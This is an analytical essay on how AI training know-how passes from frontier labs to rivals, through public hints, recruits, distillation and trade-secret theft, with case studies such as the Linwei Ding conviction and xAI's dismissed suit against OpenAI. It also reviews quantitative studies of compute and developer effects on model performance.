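### What the followers already had

DeepSeek had described GRPO in its DeepSeekMath paper of February 2024, seven months before the o1 announcement. So when OpenAI said that reinforcement learning was the key ingredient, DeepSeek already had an efficient algorithm for it and engineers who had used it on mathematics. News reports about Q* appeared a few months before the DeepSeekMath paper and might have encouraged the work, but they couldn't have supplied the algorithm.

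Many of the underlying ideas were older still. Lambert lists several papers that explored them before o1, including STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning as it solves problems, and the researchers train it further on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The main difference in 2024 was that reinforcement learning on such problems had begun to work well at a much larger scale.

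R1 may have followed o1 so quickly partly because OpenAI's and DeepSeek's base models had both recently become good enough for this training. Lambert cites several sources that suggest it became practical only with models from about 2024 onwards. A weak model almost never solves a hard problem, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. If that is right, even a very good hint would have been little use to DeepSeek in 2022.

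Everyone had the same hints. *O1 Replication Journey* came from a university team that didn't expect to match o1, while DeepSeek and Moonshot released competitors to it. Computing power and base models probably explain much of the difference. Experience with reinforcement learning must have helped DeepSeek too, even though few of its researchers had any visible connection to an American frontier lab.

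### Why it helps to know that something works

An existence proof helps most directly by reducing doubt. A follower might be considering a $10 million reinforcement-learning project that would be worth $40 million if it succeeded. If managers think it has a 20% chance of success, the expected return is 0.2 × $40 million = $8 million, which is less than the cost, so they reject it. If a rival's announcement raises their estimate to 80%, the expected return becomes $32 million and they approve it, even though the engineers may have learned nothing new about the method. These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies to any company with more proposals than computing power.

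Hints about the method also narrow the search, much as a recruit's memory of failed experiments does. In the earlier example, a team with ten candidate methods, only one of which works, needs 5.5 tests on average to find it. A hint that correctly rules out seven of the ten reduces the average to two.

Now suppose the hint might be wrong. If it has removed the method that works, the team wastes three tests on the remaining candidates, then goes back to the other seven and needs four more on average, or seven in all. If this happens with probability *p*, the average number of tests is

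2(1 − *p*) + 7*p* = 2 + 5*p*.

A hint that is wrong one time in five still reduces the average from 5.5 to 3. It stops helping only when *p* reaches 0.7, the chance that seven methods removed at random would include the right one. So a follower can gain from quite unreliable hints, as long as it goes back to the discarded methods when the others fail.

In reality, no one tells the team that one of its ten methods works. After five failures it may decide that the idea is hopeless and stop, and in this example it would then miss the right method half the time. A team that has seen o1's results has good reason to keep going, so the existence proof also makes it less likely to cancel the project too early. That may be more useful than a hint about where to look.

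### The rumours about GPT-4

Outsiders already knew that a model like GPT-4 could be built, and the rumours were about how OpenAI had done it. OpenAI released the model in March 2023 and declined to describe its architecture or size. In June George Hotz, a well-known programmer, said on a podcast that it was a mixture of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. In July the newsletter SemiAnalysis described 16 components and about 1.8 trillion parameters in total. OpenAI confirmed neither account, and the two gave conflicting numbers of components.

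Both accounts described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts. In this design, parts of each layer have several versions, called experts, and a small network sends each token to only a few of them. This lets a model store a great deal without using all its parameters for every token. Google researchers had described very large mixture-of-experts models by 2021, but these models were difficult to train, and most of the leading open models in 2023 didn't use the design.

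A follower that believed the rumour learned that the design worked in one of the best available models. In December 2023 the French company Mistral released Mixtral, an open model with eight experts in each layer, two of which process each token. A month later DeepSeek published a design with many smaller experts and some that process every token. Neither company needed the rumour to know about the technique, and no public evidence shows how much it influenced them. DeepSeek's design also differed from both descriptions of GPT-4, so the company could at most have taken the general approach from the rumour.

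The GPT-4 rumour would have helped a follower less than o1's announcement did. It concerned one design choice, and a company that copied that choice perfectly would still have lacked GPT-4's training data, its later training and the computing power to run it all.

### When a hint isn't enough

In the ten months between the Q* reports and the release of o1, no other company released a comparable model. Followers may have doubted that the reported result was real, lacked a clue to the method, or had base models that weren't yet good enough. Any of these would account for the delay, and the public record doesn't show which mattered most.

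Anthropic's Mythos models may eventually be a more recent example. In July 2026, days after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discussed what a Chinese Mythos-class model would mean, which suggests that none existed yet. It's too early to call the replication slow, because Anthropic had announced the first Mythos model only that spring, giving followers about as long as DeepSeek needed after o1. If Mythos's abilities come mostly from a very large training run, rivals could know exactly what to do and still have to wait for the chips.

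Clear failures are hard to find because companies seldom announce them. DeepSeek and Moonshot had good reason to publish their successes, but a lab that spends six months following a false rumour about a competitor has little reason to report it. The well-known cases therefore probably make public hints look more useful than they usually are.

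## What do trade-secret cases show, and what can they stop?

A company may legally work out a rival's method from public hints, but it may not copy the method from the rival's files. If it does, the rival can sue and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing documents about the company's AI supercomputers. Five months later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost a lawsuit that accused OpenAI of obtaining xAI's secrets by recruiting its staff.

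### What American law protects

The main federal law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. An article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' analyses, explains that a company suing under the Act has to prove three things:

- The information is a trade secret, so besides being valuable and protected, it must not be something that other people could readily find out by proper means.
- The defendant misappropriated it, by acquiring it through improper means or by disclosing or using it without permission.
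- The misappropriation caused or threatened harm.

Working out a method independently, or by taking apart a product you bought, does not count as improper means. The first requirement can also be a problem for a company with strong evidence of copying. Three senior engineers left Comet Technologies for a competitor, XP Power, allegedly with thousands of confidential files, and a jury awarded Comet $40 million. In 2026 an appeals court threw out the award, according to The National Law Review's *$40 Million Trade Secrets Award Vacated Due To Trial Court Error*. The trial judge had wrongly told the jury that XP Power had to prove the information was easy to find out, when Comet had to prove that it wasn't. An AI lab could find this hard to prove if its secret is a small variation on a published method.

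An employee's general skill does not belong to her employer. In 2020 Hooked Media lost a case against Apple, which had hired some of Hooked's staff. The California court held that an employer can't use trade-secret law to stop former employees from using their own knowledge, because this would amount to imposing a non-compete clause after they had left, and California doesn't enforce such clauses.

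Memory is not a complete defence, however. If an engineer memorises the exact data mixture of an unreleased model and recites it to her new employer, she has probably disclosed a trade secret, even though she took no documents. The law almost always lets her take practised judgement with her, such as a general sense of which mixtures work well, but almost never a recipe in a file. One-sentence ideas and failed experiments are harder to classify, because they can be trade secrets but are also easy to remember.

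Some states let a company argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets because her new job is so similar to her old one. California rejects this argument, known as inevitable disclosure. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer who has followed the xAI litigation, explains in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that merely possessing a secret isn't misappropriation in California, however likely its future use seems. A lab there can't win just by showing that its former head of reinforcement learning now does the same job for a rival.

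### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to develop software that helps graphics chips run AI workloads in its data centres. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying them in May 2022. He pasted their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google monitored and logged data transfers, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

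The documents described the chips Google designs for AI, the machines that hold them, a custom network card and the software that divides work among thousands of chips. They would have been useful to someone building an AI supercomputer, but they did not explain how to train a model such as Gemini. The charges did not concern training data, reward methods or model weights.

Less than a month after Ding's first upload, the head of a Beijing start-up, Rongshu, offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding later spent five months in China and joined meetings to raise money for the company. By the end of May 2023 he had also founded his own firm, Zhisuan, which planned to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. That November he sent its staff a document claiming experience with Google's platform and proposing to "replicate and upgrade it". He did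 not tell Google about either company. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make him appear to be at work.

Google first caught him in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, then signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads, which Google found three weeks later, after learning that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. By then the oldest upload was 19 months old. Google's network history had recorded the copying, but the company hadn't recognised it as theft.

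Accounts of how much he took differ. The indictment alleged more than 1,000 files, and Mint reported more than 500. Prosecutors later counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* mentions only "more than two thousand pages". The larger totals may cover everything he uploaded, and the smaller ones only the documents that contained the charged secrets.

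### Why the espionage convictions did not last

The jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Less than seven months later, the judge, Vince Chhabria, set aside all seven espionage counts.

Prosecutors can prove theft of trade secrets without showing any connection to a foreign state. For economic espionage, they must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an entity it controls. When Ding tried to get the charges dismissed before trial, Chhabria ruled that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News Service.

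The problem was that prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the autumn of 2023. They replied that he had downloaded the same files to his own computer that December, when he clearly had such plans. Chhabria doubted that they had presented the download to the jury as a theft. He also found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from his actions in September or October.

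In June 2026 Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Prosecutors could appeal against that ruling, but in the days after it they had not said whether they would (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*).

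On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years, according to Atkins (2026), in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, while his lawyers wanted three months of home confinement. NDTV Profit reported that Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient. Ding also has to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Mint and NDTV Profit, which both relied on the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, put his fine at $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, put it at $2,500.

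The case proves that an insider could take many valuable documents from one of the world's best-resourced technology companies over nearly a year, but it doesn't show that the documents helped a competitor. Ding's lawyers told the court that Zhisuan was defunct, and there is no public evidence that it built the supercomputer he promised investors. A company that tried to build one would still have needed chip designers, a factory willing to make the chips and a lot of money. The Soviet bomb team had the equivalent of all these and still spent four years working from Fuchs's material.

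### What xAI accused OpenAI of doing

According to xAI, eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. The company accused two of the engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of copying its source code. Both had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging service. xAI sued Li in August and OpenAI in September.

OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) argued that xAI had described its former employees' actions but no wrongdoing by OpenAI. xAI had pointed to a link that the recruiter sent Li shortly before he uploaded the code. OpenAI said the link led to documents about pay and benefits, and noted that xAI itself said Li had uploaded the code to a personal account. xAI also accepted that Fraiture had deleted his copies before he started at OpenAI. Li never started there because OpenAI withdrew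 its offer.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to the eight departures, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI then asked for six months to look for more evidence, but Lin refused, saying that it should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

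xAI's new complaint, filed in March, came down to one event. It alleged that Li had given a presentation to OpenAI while it was recruiting him, and had revealed how xAI used reinforcement learning and other later training to develop its Grok 4 model. If true, this would be a clear example of frontier training know-how passing from one lab to another, and far closer to the subject of model recipes than anything in Ding's files.

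Lin dismissed the new complaint on 15 June. She gave three main reasons, which matter to any lab that interviews a rival's staff.

Lin first considered whether OpenAI had encouraged Li to reveal secrets. As part of its case, xAI cited OpenAI's questions to him about his earlier projects. Lin called such questions "a routine part of the hiring process", according to MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026). She wrote that if they were enough to suggest wrongdoing, employers could face liability whenever they asked candidates about past work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

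The next question was whether OpenAI knew it was hearing secrets. According to an account of the ruling on Mondaq, xAI needed the court to make three inferences. The first was that Li showed or read out a slide marked "confidential". The second was that the engineers listening took this to mean confidential to xAI, though it could have referred to his recruitment talks with OpenAI. The third was that they realised the material was a trade secret and not merely sensitive. Lin thought each step had an innocent explanation that xAI had given no facts to rule out. If the three steps were independent and each 70% likely, the chance that all three were true would be only 34%.

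Finally, even if Li did reveal secrets, xAI alleged only that OpenAI had received them. Lin held that passively receiving a secret is not unlawful acquisition, which requires the recipient to do something to get it. A candidate who volunteers secrets may be liable, but the company isn't liable just for hearing them. The same reasoning would probably protect a researcher who hears a rival's method at a party. Knowingly using the secret afterwards could create liability, but the owner would have to prove the use.

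Lin made these rulings without hearing evidence. At this stage a judge assumes the factual allegations are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim.

| Question | xAI's allegation | OpenAI's reply | What Lin decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Li and Fraiture copy xAI's files? | Yes, around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers | It had no part in anything they did | Nothing, in the case against OpenAI |
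| Did Li reveal training methods to OpenAI? | Yes, in a recruiting presentation | The presentation never took place | Nothing, since the claim failed even if he did |
| Did OpenAI encourage him to? | Yes, through its questions and its continued interest in him | It recruited him in the ordinary way | The alleged facts did not support this |
| Did OpenAI use xAI's secrets? | Yes, in an earlier complaint | No | The alleged facts did not support this |

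xAI lost because it couldn't describe enough wrongdoing by OpenAI to be allowed to look for proof, so the ruling leaves open whether any know-how moved. Lin dismissed the case permanently because she thought another attempt would be "futile", according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*.

OpenAI then asked xAI to pay $1,041,859.90 of its legal fees, arguing that xAI had sued in bad faith. xAI replied that it had evidence of former employees taking confidential information, Clough (2026) reports in *XAI Fights OpenAI's $1 Million Trade Secrets Fee Bid*. The court rejected OpenAI's request on 30 September. xAI's allegations had fallen short but were not "objectively specious", according to Konnath (2026) in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, which uses xAI's newer name.

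### The separate case against Li

xAI did much better against Li himself. On 2 September 2025 it obtained a temporary order that barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its information in his possession. He also had to hand over his devices and accounts. The order reflected an early view that xAI was likely to win, not a finding after a trial.

The day before xAI sued Li, the FBI had searched his home, car and hotel room as part of a criminal investigation. He therefore refused to answer many of xAI's questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Judge Lin ordered him to attend questioning under oath, but allowed him to invoke that right question by question. In autumn 2025, according to Beck Reed Riden, the next step was a 2 December hearing on a longer-lasting order. The dismissal of the case against OpenAI did not decide the one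 against Li.

Tishler points out that the early victory over Li weakened the case against OpenAI. Because Li never worked there, xAI could not argue that he had used its secrets in his new job. But if xAI mainly wanted to keep its code out of OpenAI, blocking him mattered more than a chance of winning damages later. A lab that catches someone with copied files before they start a new job can get a court to act within days or weeks.

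### Apple's complaint about hardware

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, contains much of what xAI's lacked, although it concerns consumer devices and not AI models. Apple alleges that a former engineer kept a company laptop and used a flaw in the login system to download files after joining OpenAI. It also alleges that OpenAI asked candidates to bring "actual parts" and prototypes to interviews, which goes well beyond asking about past work. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Larson's *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* reports that OpenAI agreed in October not to use the disputed information while the case continues, although Apple describes this as a court order. On 27 November OpenAI filed counterclaims, alleging that an employee who worked there for six months between two periods at Apple moved more than 100 confidential files to personal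 accounts and then described an unreleased product to Apple executives. Apple denies using him to obtain secrets. *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026) notes that neither side has proved its allegations and that the trial is due to start on 19 July 2027.

### Proving that a lab used a secret

If its case had survived, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI acquired, disclosed or used its secrets. Use is often easy to see in other industries. For example, a salesman might leave with a customer list, and six months later his new employer is calling the customers. In a 2015 software case, Autodesk said a competitor's program contained the same odd bugs as its own, which would be very unlikely unless someone had copied the code.

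Companies have also successfully used a rival's fast progress as evidence that it took their secrets. WeRide, a self-driving car developer, accused its former chief executive and a former head of hardware of taking its code to a new firm, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left, AllRide demonstrated driving abilities that WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the middle of the front of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it elsewhere. The expert testified that WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position. A federal judge found this evidence convincing enough to order AllRide, before any trial, to stop.

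Speed is much weaker evidence of theft between AI labs. DeepSeek took 130 days to match o1, but it had published its main training algorithm months before OpenAI announced o1. A court that treated fast progress as a sign of theft could easily punish a company for being good at research. Fast progress counted against AllRide because it was a new firm with no record of its own. OpenAI had been training large language models for years before it recruited anyone from xAI.

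Tishler thinks AI cases are especially hard because even the companies that build these models don't fully understand how they work. She quotes Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitting this. But a company can know how it trained a model without fully understanding how the model reaches an answer.

 

An engineer may know exactly which data and reward method her team used even if she cannot explain why the model gave a particular answer. A court could learn the same facts from the training code, experiment logs and internal messages. The main obstacle is that a company can normally get its opponent's records only after a judge lets the case proceed, and those records may contain the facts it needs to persuade the judge. Some other industries have this problem too, but there a competitor's product more often reveals the copying.

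Even full access to the evidence might not settle a dispute about where an idea came from. The people involved may not know whether a new method came from a recruit, a paper or their own experiments, and their meeting notes may not record it. A copied file is easier to trace because it has a name, a date and often an exact match on someone else's computer.

This is probably why so many of these cases involve copied files. Ding uploaded PDFs, xAI accused Li and Fraiture of copying code, and Apple's complaint includes downloads and physical parts. xAI's final complaint against OpenAI came closest to being about something said aloud, and it failed before the court heard evidence. Trade-secret law therefore works best against the theft of a recipe and worst against the other kinds of know-how a recruit carries.

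### How late the cases arrive

Ding's first upload was in May 2022. Prosecutors charged him 22 months later, the jury convicted him after 44 months, and he received his sentence after 51. If the secret had been a training method, much of its value would have gone by then. At the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months. Over 44 months, it would fall by a factor of

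2^(44/8) = 2^5.5 ≈ 45.

A method that was among the best at the time of the theft would have been badly out of date by the verdict, unless later methods were built on it. Designs for chips and data centres may keep their value longer, because they take years to replace.

Some criminal cases take much longer. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Civil courts can act quickly, as the order against Li shows, but they can help only if the owner discovers the copying in time. Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads.

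### Does suing give the secret away?

A company has to describe its secret specifically enough for the defendant to respond, which could reveal the secret. But the public descriptions have been vague. xAI's October 2025 complaint listed its source code, its methods for splitting text into tokens, and its approach to cabling and cooling data centres. A competitor could learn from this list what xAI considered valuable, but not how any of it worked. The indictment of Ding named the main components of Google's AI chips but did not explain in detail how to build them. Google had already described several of these components in research papers.

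Courts can also keep documents sealed and limit who sees them. A company risks exposing more later, when it has to convince a court that its method isn't generally known. Its opponent's lawyers and experts may then examine the method closely, even if the opponent's engineers can't. xAI's case against OpenAI never reached that stage. A complaint can also help recruiters slightly, since it may name the people who worked on a valuable system.

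### Does the threat of a lawsuit deter anyone?

Companies filed 1,552 trade-secret cases in American federal courts in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024 and the most since the Defend Trade Secrets Act took effect, according to figures from the legal data company Lex Machina cited by Mondaq. The total covers every industry. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the growing use of such cases in AI to competition for engineers and the shortage of other legal protection for AI technology.

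These numbers can't show whether lawsuits deter theft. Filings could rise because more people are taking secrets, more people are changing jobs, or companies are more willing to sue. The filings also leave out any thefts that lawsuits deterred, such as when an engineer decides not to copy a file.

Individual cases are just as hard to interpret. Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands of files from Google before leaving its self-driving car project. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice. President Trump pardoned him before he served any prison time. The sentence did not deter Ding, who began copying Google's files less than two years after it was imposed, but it may have deterred others.

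At Ding's sentencing, Chhabria said that deterring others was one reason to send him to prison. Ding's lawyers replied that the publicity was enough, since he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company and might have to leave the United States. Neither argument was based on a measurement. But the lawyers may be right that a well-paid engineer fears losing a career most. xAI had offered Li and Fraiture millions of dollars in pay and shares, and $189,000 in restitution is small by comparison.

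OpenAI withdrew Li's offer after the allegations against him became known. A company that hires someone with stolen files risks a court order against its products, so it has good reason to tell recruits to bring nothing with them. It has much less reason to stop them talking about what they remember, because Lin's ruling protects ordinary questions about past work and rivals would struggle to prove that the company used the answers.

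## How much of followers' progress comes through people?

Suppose a follower hires a reasoning specialist from a frontier lab, and eight months later its new model is much better at mathematics. The specialist may have brought the method with her, or her colleagues may have read it in a paper, trained their model on a rival's answers, worked the method out themselves or used more chips. The benchmark score would look the same in every case, and outsiders usually have only the model, some papers and a partial list of staff.

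Better records could help to separate these explanations, although each kind of evidence can mislead.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A recruit brought the method | The team's experiments change soon after she arrives and match her old lab's unpublished choices | The company may have hired her because it had already decided to work on the problem |
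| The team read about it | Several followers adopt the method soon after a paper appears | A recruit may have told them which paper to take seriously |
| The follower distilled a rival's model | Its model shares the rival's mannerisms and mistakes, and progress slows when the rival cuts off access | The text may have come from the open web or from a third company's model |
| The team found it alone | Dated logs or papers contain earlier versions | A public hint may have persuaded managers to pay for the work |
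| The follower used more computing power | The old method gives a similar gain when run at a larger scale | Keeping a larger run stable may have required new know-how |

Progress may not divide neatly into shares. If a recruit's method needs 10,000 chips to work, and the old method gains nothing from the extra chips, the model improves only when the lab has the new method and the chips. You could then credit the whole gain to either the recruit or the hardware.

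### Distillation or independent discovery?

Lambert notes in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that Anthropic has publicly complained of "distillation attacks" on its models. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that a distilled model often shares mannerisms with the model it was distilled from, and he hoped someone would develop a statistical test based on these resemblances.

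Even a good test might not identify the original teacher. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open models are now strong enough to serve as teachers themselves. A follower's model could resemble Claude because it learned from an open model that had learned from Claude.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a frontier model's text gives a follower a cheap start on reasoning, but argues that distillation is "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese labs' progress. That claim is an opinion rather than a measurement. To test it properly, a frontier lab would have to cut off a follower's access to its models completely while the follower changed nothing else. Distillation also needs people to choose the questions, filter the answers and run the training. A follower could easily distil a rival's model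 and hire the rival's staff in the same year.

Dates are the best evidence of independent discovery. DeepSeek's main reinforcement-learning algorithm predated o1, so DeepSeek could not have got it from o1's answers or from anyone who left OpenAI after the launch. Few followers leave such clear public evidence of when they developed their methods.

### What the "secret sauce" study measured

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much a model's performance depends on who built it. They gathered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. Their regression, with words in place of most of the symbols, is

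ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + *b* log₁₀(*c*) + period + developer + residual,

where *y* is the model's score after a correction for guessing. Its training computation, *c*, is 6 × parameters × training tokens. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures how much better a company does than small developers that use the same computation in the same period, and the residual is whatever is peculiar to one model.

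Mertens and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.79, which means that ten times the computation would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Any other term can be converted into an equivalent amount of computation. DeepSeek's developer term is 0.28, and 10^(0.28/0.79) ≈ 2.3, so its models scored on average as well as a small developer's models would with 2.3 times the computation.

The researchers divided up the differences between models using a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. Computation accounted for 32% of the differences across all 809 models. Developer effects accounted for 14–18% according to the paper's summary, and for up to 34% in narrower samples. In the full sample, 47% of the variation was specific to individual models.

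Mertens and colleagues separately calculated how much of the best model's performance in each period came from computation. Adding up the model's terms, they found a share of 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B at the start and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the end, which they summarise as 80–90% of frontier performance. They also broke down the improvement between the two models, and did the same for the smallest model able to score about 15%.

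| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Smallest model: Google's Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Nvidia's Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, as published | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, computation grew about 5,000-fold, more than enough to explain the whole improvement. Among the small models, computation fell 50-fold with no loss of performance, and developer effects contributed about as much to that reduction as shared progress did.

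OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation GPT-4.5 used, so the frontier result relies on an outside estimate. When Mertens and colleagues excluded such estimates, the best model became DeepSeek V3 and computation grew only about 80-fold, though it was still the largest contributor. The published components of that version of the analysis don't add up to its stated total, so its ranking of the factors is safer to use than the exact amounts.

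### Why a developer effect isn't the same as a secret

Microsoft has one of the largest developer effects in the study, equivalent to about 60 times a small developer's computation. Its models from those years include the small Phi models, which it trained partly on text written by larger models. It described this approach in public papers. Mertens and colleagues count good data, teacher models and skilled engineering as part of the "secret sauce", so a company can have a lot of it even if it keeps few secrets.

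Minitron 4B, the efficient model in the table, is a similar case. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and retraining the smaller one with the larger one as its teacher. The study seems to count only the computation used for retraining. If so, part of Minitron's apparent efficiency comes from training that Nvidia had already done on the larger model.

The effects for the leading labs are also very uncertain. OpenAI's is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, so the data can't rule out that OpenAI was no more efficient than small developers. The small developers are an odd baseline, because many of their models are presumably adapted from Meta's or Alibaba's and contain those companies' know-how. Most of the data came from a public leaderboard on which 770 models shared 211 base models.

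If an engineer takes a method to a rival and soon everyone uses it, the gain shifts from the equation's developer term to its period term. A small developer effect could therefore mean that a lab has few valuable secrets or that its secrets spread within months.

The computation term also includes some know-how, because keeping a training run going across tens of thousands of chips takes experienced engineers. So even if computation accounts for 88% of GPT-4.5's performance, it doesn't follow that anyone with enough money could have built it.

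Each company's models vary so much in efficiency that the effect of a hire is hard to see. After allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its computation as one at the 10th. A company's teams can presumably use most of the same secrets, so much of this spread must come from specialisation, fine-tuning and luck. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, a recruit who tripled her new employer's efficiency would shift its average by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The company would need to release about 14 models before she arrived and 14 afterwards for that shift to equal two standard errors.

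### The missing reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the computation such models use while answering. When they added these models back, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor. The sample also ends six months after OpenAI announced o1, so it contains very little of what followed.

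This gap is serious because o1 is the best-known recent case of a frontier lab withholding a valuable method. The study's results for hard mathematics problems suggest that methods may matter more there. Developer effects played a somewhat larger role, and the spread within a company grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Applying the 80–90% figure to the models of 2026 would be a mistake.

### Is a leaked method worth as much to a small lab?

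Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A method that works very well at Anthropic's scale may do less for companies like these.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether efficiency gains depend on scale. They began with an estimate that better methods made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Then they removed modern features from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. The features they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total. Adding other researchers' estimates for methods outside the experiment still left the total below 100-fold.

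Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, in a range of sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformers to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the amounts of computation used in 2023, they estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold from all methods. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and DeepMind's 2022 finding about how to balance model size against training text account for 88% of that gain. The largest model they trained had only 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are long extrapolations.

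Both of those changes appeared in public papers, so if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the two most valuable advances of the period reached followers without anyone having to change jobs.

Their results also give a rough idea of how much of a method's benefit a small lab misses. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by about 63% a year, while the computation used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Since ln 1.63 / ln 4.1 ≈ 0.35, the advantage rises roughly with computation to the power of 0.35. A follower with a tenth of the computation would get an advantage about 10^0.35 ≈ 2.2 times smaller. If a secret method depended on scale as strongly and tripled efficiency at a frontier lab, it would improve this follower's efficiency by a factor of only about 1.4.

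Most of the smaller improvements gave a similar proportional gain at every size tested, so a small improvement learned from a rival should be about as useful to a small lab as to a large one.

A small lab may still need a tip more when the method depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a method can look unimpressive in small tests, so a lab that can't afford large ones might abandon it. A recruit who had seen it work at full scale could prevent that mistake. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) adds that companies with more computing power can also search more widely for methods that work at any scale.

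*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have developed methods suited to large budgets because budgets were growing. If so, followers with few chips might do better to develop methods for their own circumstances than to copy a frontier lab's.

### How much time does a secret save?

Suppose a method multiplies a follower's efficiency by *f*, and its effective compute would grow by a factor of *g* each year without it. The follower would need *t* years to make up for not having the method, where *g*^*t* = *f*, so

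*t* = ln *f* / ln *g*.

If hardware contributes a factor of 5 a year and other methods contribute 3, then *g* is 15. Learning a method that triples efficiency saves 1.10 / 2.71 ≈ 0.41 years, or about five months. If hardware contributes 10 instead of 5, *g* is 30 and the saving falls to about four months.

| Efficiency gain from the secret | Months saved if *g* = 3 (no new hardware) | Months saved if *g* = 15 | Months saved if *g* = 30 |
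|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 7.6 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 3× | 12.0 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 10× | 25.2 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| 100× | 50.3 | 20.4 | 16.2 |

A leaked method saves the most time for a follower that is otherwise progressing slowly. If export controls stop a company from adding chips, for example, each leaked method saves it more months, unless the method needs a scale the company can't reach.

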